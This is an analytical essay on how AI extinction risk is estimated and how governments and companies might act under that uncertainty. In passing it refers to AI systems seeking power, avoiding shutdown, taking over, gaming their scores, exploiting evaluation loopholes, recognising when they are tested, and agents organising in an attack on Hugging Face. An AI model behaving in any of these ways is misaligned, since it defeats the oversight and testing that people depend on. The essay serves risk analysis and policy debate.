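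Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by reasoning through the steps that lead to it works when a well-tested theory connects those steps. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to extrapolate how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as many calculations as a human brain, but even if they are right, that wouldn't show whether people could control it.

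That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success on ordinary questions, which is often why people trust their judgement, is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million questions under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

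Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than the 172 questions in the tournament.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but set them aside because they think anyone who wants restrictive policies carries the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't help show whether the estimates are too high overall.

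### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to reason through the steps is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, an existential catastrophe is caused by AI systems that surpass the best humans at work such as research and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show the effect of lowering or raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

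| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
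| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Result** | **5%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Carlsmith's own figures give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the third step should be 30% or 50%, yet changes of that size across the chain alter the result almost sevenfold. Moving each of the first five steps up or down by twenty points instead gives a range from about 0.5% to 25%. The chain makes the reasoning explicit, but each probability is still a personal judgement.

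It is more useful for locating disagreements. The first two steps concern whether people will build such systems, and progress since 2021 has made both look more likely. But even someone certain of both would get only

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

Rapid progress alone can therefore at most double Carlsmith's estimate. Any further rise has to come from the later steps, which concern how the systems behave and whether people can stop them. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

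One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps pushes estimates down. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won, and although events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, the calculation ignored that a candidate who survives the early stages has shown a strength that helps in the later ones. People also hesitate to give any single step 95% or more, so adding steps lowers the estimate even when the steps are nearly certain.

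The opposite objection is that a chain may leave steps out, which makes the result too high. Carlsmith's chain ends with humanity losing power rather than going extinct. If extinction followed such a loss half the time, his rounded 5% would fall to about 2.6%. A chain can also omit whole routes to disaster, such as a person using AI to design a pathogen, which makes the total too low, and nobody knows which of these errors is largest.

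Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step is very large. Suppose a chain has two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The average is 25%, but three times out of four the true risk is below 10%. Bates's own best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is under 3%. The average still matters for a single decision about whether to take the gamble, because it includes the 81% case. The spread is mainly a reason to investigate which case is real.

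### Surveys of AI researchers

The latest large survey of AI researchers did not collect probability estimates. In June and July 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies (4.3%). Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 8.8% misinformation and 10.6% malicious use. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large.

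O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology. But their question measures priorities, and someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. They deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, because they think such questions hide researchers' uncertainty and treat them as having a special ability to predict.

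A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high estimates. In the journal version of the results, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

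The survey had 2,778 participants, about 15% of the researchers contacted. If everyone who did not take part would have answered below 5%, as few as about 8% of those contacted could hold a view of 5% or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because of the survey's framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that bias was anywhere near that large. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a few worried specialists did not produce the headline figure. But this result also makes the figure weaker evidence about AI, because people who have barely considered a question may pick 5% to mean "unlikely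 but possible".

Estimates can depend far more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the researchers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

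Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This too is a preference rather than an estimate of probability, since someone who thinks extinction is only 2% likely could consider that enough reason to slow down.

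### Why long discussion did not produce agreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard each other's arguments, in which case discussion should reduce the disagreement. The study included 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the two groups worked together to find the questions that divided them. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

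Neither group moved much towards the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The participants had looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their answers implied that learning the outcome of one of the best questions about such events would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement came from broader views about how the world works, including how quickly it changes and how far to trust a theoretical argument that has no precedent.

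The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. As 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out, even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. These figures cover more than extinction, but they suggest that many sceptics object more to how soon disaster is predicted than to the idea that it could happen.

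The study shows that well-informed people can exchange their best arguments for weeks and still differ by a factor of more than 100, which is hard to explain if either side has conclusive evidence. With only 22 participants, it can't show how common these views are.

### The warnings of 2026

The estimates that reached the public in 2026 are mostly higher than those in the surveys, but they describe different events.

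| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Scott Alexander | AI causes human extinction | None given | 20% to 33% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, which people might survive | Three years | "High risk", or roughly 50% at full speed |

Pinker takes Alexander's range from two of his essays, where the estimates are one in five and one in three. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

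Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Christiano's 50% over three years is about 21% a year, but his estimate covers more outcomes and assumes full speed.

All of these are personal judgements, but they have different kinds of support. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic and sees how unreleased models behave. He is in a position to know whether the company has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so his statement that it doesn't have one yet is more informative than his percentage, which he didn't derive. Alexander has no such access, but he has published his arguments, so readers can assess them without trusting him. Christiano has long technical experience and describes a specific mechanism, in which training rewards models for gaming their scores. That mechanism supports the early premises of the argument from specification gaming better than it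 supports a three-year deadline.

Verbal estimates are also hard to interpret. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he was calling the risk of takeover "high". He may have become more worried or just chosen a different word. Numbers don't entirely solve this, because people disagree about what counts as a high or low number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, a label that Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for a figure about a thousand times lower.

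Many of the people alarmed about AI know one another and learned from the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Newport quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more concerned. They may know more, or people who take the danger seriously may be more likely to join such companies early and rise in them. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the estimates alone.

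### Naming the hazard and the weakness

Benthall would ask anyone who gives a percentage to specify the hazard, what is exposed to it and why it is vulnerable. In one common story, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard is the virus, and biologists and public health experts know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible and how well people could contain it. Benthall adds that if it is possible, somebody might eventually make it without AI. AI's contribution is the risk it adds. For example, if the chance of a lethal release by 2050 were 2% without AI and 5% with it, AI would add three percentage points, and better defences against disease would lower the total risk, not only AI's share.

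In a takeover, people lose control of their future, whether or not they die. How vulnerable they are depends partly on whether they could cut off the supply of energy and computer parts, and on who would pay to keep the AI running while it took over. Benthall wants social scientists to study these questions, in part by looking at how groups of people have dominated one another.

Following his advice would replace one vague number with several narrower ones, some of which researchers could investigate. Someone would still have to use judgement to combine them, and the list would leave out any hazards nobody has thought of. But if a person says 10% and can't say whether most of that comes from viruses, hacked weapons or a slow loss of control, others have very little to check.

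### Does refusing to give a number avoid the problem?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that there is no alternative to guessing. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that every decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose that a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, *p*, and that its cost could otherwise save a million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the policy is worthwhile if

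*p* × 0.1 × 8 billion > 1 million,

which means that *p* must exceed 0.125%. Officials who accept the other figures and reject the policy are acting as if *p* is lower than that, even if they refuse to state a probability.

The counter-reply is that knowing the threshold doesn't help if the estimates fall far on both sides of it. At 0.01%, the policy would give up a million lives to save an expected 80,000. At one in three, it would save about 267 million. With estimates running from near zero to a third, we can't tell whether the policy is a terrible use of money or an extraordinarily good one.

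The figure of a tenth is also a guess, and it might have the wrong sign. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that they can't be confident restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably.

Another reader pointed out that what a probability of extinction means depends on what people are assumed to do. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because people create the hazard and developers work on controlling their systems partly to make them useful. Christiano's figure is clearer than most because he states that it assumes AI development at full speed. Deciding whether to adopt a policy requires at least two such estimates, one with the policy and one without.

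The counter-reply is weaker when the policies being compared address the same risk. If one precaution would cut the chance of extinction by a fifth and another of equal cost would cut it by a tenth, the first is better whether that chance is 0.01% or 33%. A reliable value of *p* matters most when governments decide how much to spend on preventing extinction rather than on hospitals or schools.

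## How should governments and companies act on evidence about systems that do not yet exist?

Governments and companies have to choose policies long before anyone can settle how likely a catastrophe is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that achieve nothing or do harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. More than 100 experts worked on the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

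Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks from future capabilities, researchers still depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Evidence can also quickly become outdated. The assessment, which covers work published before December 2025, concludes that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people with no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face came about seven months after that cut-off. It doesn't refute the conclusion, since the agents never gained control of OpenAI, but an official who relied on the assessment in early July would not have known that hundreds of agents could organise themselves.

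### When does a precaution pay?

Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. Judged by average costs, the precaution pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If delaying AI development costs $200 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion disaster, the delay is worth its cost only if the probability of the disaster is above 2%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore support the delay, even though they think the disaster probably won't happen.

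The rule works poorly when the loss is enormous. If someone values the loss at $10 quadrillion, to include future generations, the threshold falls to one in 50,000, and nobody can estimate the probability of extinction that precisely. The delay might also make disaster more likely, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If the delay lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points in one way and raises it by 0.02 in another, it does net harm, and a larger *L* increases that harm. The decision then depends on which of two tiny, unmeasured probabilities is bigger.

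A precaution may also fail. If it works only with probability *e*, the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

A delay that works half the time is justified only if the chance of disaster is at least 4%. If it works only a tenth of the time, that chance must be at least 20%.

The simple rule also ignores the option of waiting for more information. Suppose that *p* is 5%, and that a perfect test in a year's time will reveal whether the danger is real. Acting now costs $200 billion. A government that waits pays the $200 billion only if the test finds a danger, which comes to $10 billion on average. But a real danger might strike, or become impossible to stop, before the result arrives. If the chance of that is *w*, the average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

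0.05 × (*w* × 10,000 + (1 − *w*) × 200).

Waiting is cheaper if *w* is below about 39%. Much of the dispute over extinction is about *w*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual deployment to expose problems while people can still fix them, which would make *w* small. Paul Christiano's view implies a large *w*, because he thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year and be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

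The value of waiting also depends on how good the test is. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but misses half of real dangers. A clean result would then lower the probability only from 5% to about 2.6%, which is still above the 2% threshold. The government should take the precaution whatever the result, so it gains nothing by waiting. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations and recognise tests more often, which weakens the case for waiting.

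### Acting on demonstrated harm

Some people want governments to regulate harms that AI has already caused and not to base laws on predictions. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that a proposed ban on superintelligence would sacrifice tangible benefits "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". Its president, Daniel Castro, wants safety work such as research, testing and security to proceed alongside development.

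Rules made after something goes wrong can work well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. The market recovered, which gave regulators the chance to learn from the crash and introduce new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their systems. Although a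 real incident prompted the bill, officials could use the new power before a particular model had harmed anyone.

One objection to waiting for evidence of harm is that some first failures may be impossible to undo. For example, developers can't recall a model once they have let the public download it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Another objection is that harm is easier to demonstrate for some risks than others. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and have commercial reasons not to publish it.

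Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence as the foundation of policy in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), but they too rejected waiting passively for it. They wanted governments to help produce evidence faster, for instance by encouraging testing before release and protecting independent researchers who look for faults. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for producing evidence, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The two groups' proposals were closer than their titles suggest, and both Casper and Bommasani later helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But agreeing to collect evidence doesn't settle how much of it would justify stopping a company from training a model.

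### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof for acting when a mistake could cause serious and permanent damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage. That version lets governments weigh costs. Stricter versions require whoever creates a risk to prove that it is acceptable.

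Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes a position close to the strict version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks nobody should build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to make it safe, which he expects to take many years. If China were determined to race regardless, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

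The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strict precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that inaction and regulation both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid every option. In the case of AI, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) warns that a ban would slow medical advances and give China an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with likely harms such as inequality.

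Sunstein's objection shows that precautions create risks of their own, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. A country that pauses AI development can resume it, though too late for patients who needed a new drug in the meantime, whereas extinction is irreversible. This asymmetry makes precaution appealing, but a government still has to ask whether a pause would reduce the danger or only change who creates it.

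### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an unusually sweeping precautionary AI bill on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

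The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that people could easily modify to reach that level. A system could therefore count as superintelligent without surpassing the best humans at anything.

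The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors had themselves described existing models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". They had also said that models could get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' own description, the ban would cover leading systems already in use. It would apply to anyone who developed, possessed, funded or deployed one, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

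This is a strong objection to the drafting. The sponsors could answer that they mean to cover existing systems, because some have already shown dangerous abilities. Under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, so an existing model might be kept in a weakened form. But the ability to speed up research is hard to separate from a general ability to write good code. A court applying the phrase "could lead to" would also have to decide whether today's methods lead to superintelligence at all, which AI researchers disagree about.

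Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the existing bill uses that term only once and never defines it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As Lifland quotes him, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a simple ban would miss how much the practice varies. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently, which is very different from letting a model build its successor without human understanding. He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The length of the wait would be easy to check, but someone would have to decide which models were significantly more capable.

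### Commitments triggered by a test

Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer says in advance what it will do if a test shows that a model has a specified capability. It might promise to strengthen its security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can support the same commitment, because a sceptic expects that the developer will have to do little to keep it.

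Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several developers also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A strict trigger would have required these safeguards only after tests showed that the models had this capability.

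Such commitments depend on a company's willingness to keep them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, and says that none of the three took meaningful steps to back them up. The office published it on 3 September, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment test results.

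The trigger also needs a reliable measurement. If a company had promised to pause once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen on both sides of that limit, depending on how METR counted cheating. A developer and a regulator could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test unless they had agreed beforehand how to count cheating.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks risk assessment is still too immature for anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe without making contested judgements. A cap would require fewer of these judgements, but it would also hold back harmless research, and it could become less effective if better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

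### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was six weeks or more, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had set itself a higher standard than it then met, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

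The company took this precaution while still opposing a general pause. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he now thinks developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate what such measures would achieve. Lifland gives these median results.

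| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

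Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. But the estimates for waiting periods are generous because they assume that developers apply the wait consistently while AI progress accelerates. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment. All the figures depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up research, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

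The comparison suggests that a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that does little to postpone dangerous AI. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, whereas a waiting period keeps the newest model out of that research. But days of delay don't measure the whole benefit, because the six weeks of security work could be worth far more than the table implies if they prevented a theft. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic improved during that time to judge whether the precaution worked.

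They would also need some assurance that it would act the same way again. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be aligned. When Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic with the supervision of banks, Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, because they would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

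### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever the cause. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include strengthening critical infrastructure, building tools to detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions to respond to unfamiliar threats.

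These measures need less agreement about the future because many of them pay for part of their cost now. If a precaution also brings ordinary benefits worth *B*, it pays when

*p* > (*C* − *B*) ÷ *L*.

Better network security that costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of ordinary cybercrime is worth buying even if *p* is zero, so people who expect superintelligence and people who think it impossible could both support it.

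Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of technology suggests a weakness in resilience. They expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, but hospitals and power companies may be just as slow to adopt defences against it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to allow enough time for "society to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Some resilience measures would also be of little use against an AI that could defeat human control, since recovery requires people who are still able to act.

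A related proposal is to put present harms first while preparing for later ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that policymakers should focus mostly on more urgent problems, but that developers would eventually have to solve alignment if they wanted to build superintelligence. It expected research on present misalignment to provide clues to the later problem, which is a good reason to fund that research whether or not one expects superintelligence.

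The Brookings case also depended on a forecast that there was still plenty of time, because "not a shred of evidence" showed that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than a quarter of the company's research and development work. Present harms are no less urgent, but policymakers can no longer use that forecast to justify putting off preparation. A plan that postpones preparation needs to state what evidence would change its priorities, such as a measured contribution by AI to AI research, and Brookings did not specify any.

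### What could both sides accept?

People with very different forecasts support independent testing, incident reporting and stronger security. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three, although he considers Amodei's overall plan much too weak. Such evaluators would also serve Narayanan and Kapoor's goal of reducing uncertainty. ITIF favours more testing and security work but didn't endorse these rules. If-then commitments could win similar support when an outside body checks the test and the law enforces the response.

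The agreement would probably break down if a new model passed its tests but evaluators saw that it often suspected it was being tested. By ITIF's reasoning, development should continue while researchers improve the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would allow the model to be used with limits on what it could access. Lifland would want a pause to continue, because passing the tests would fall well short of showing with high confidence that such a model is safe.
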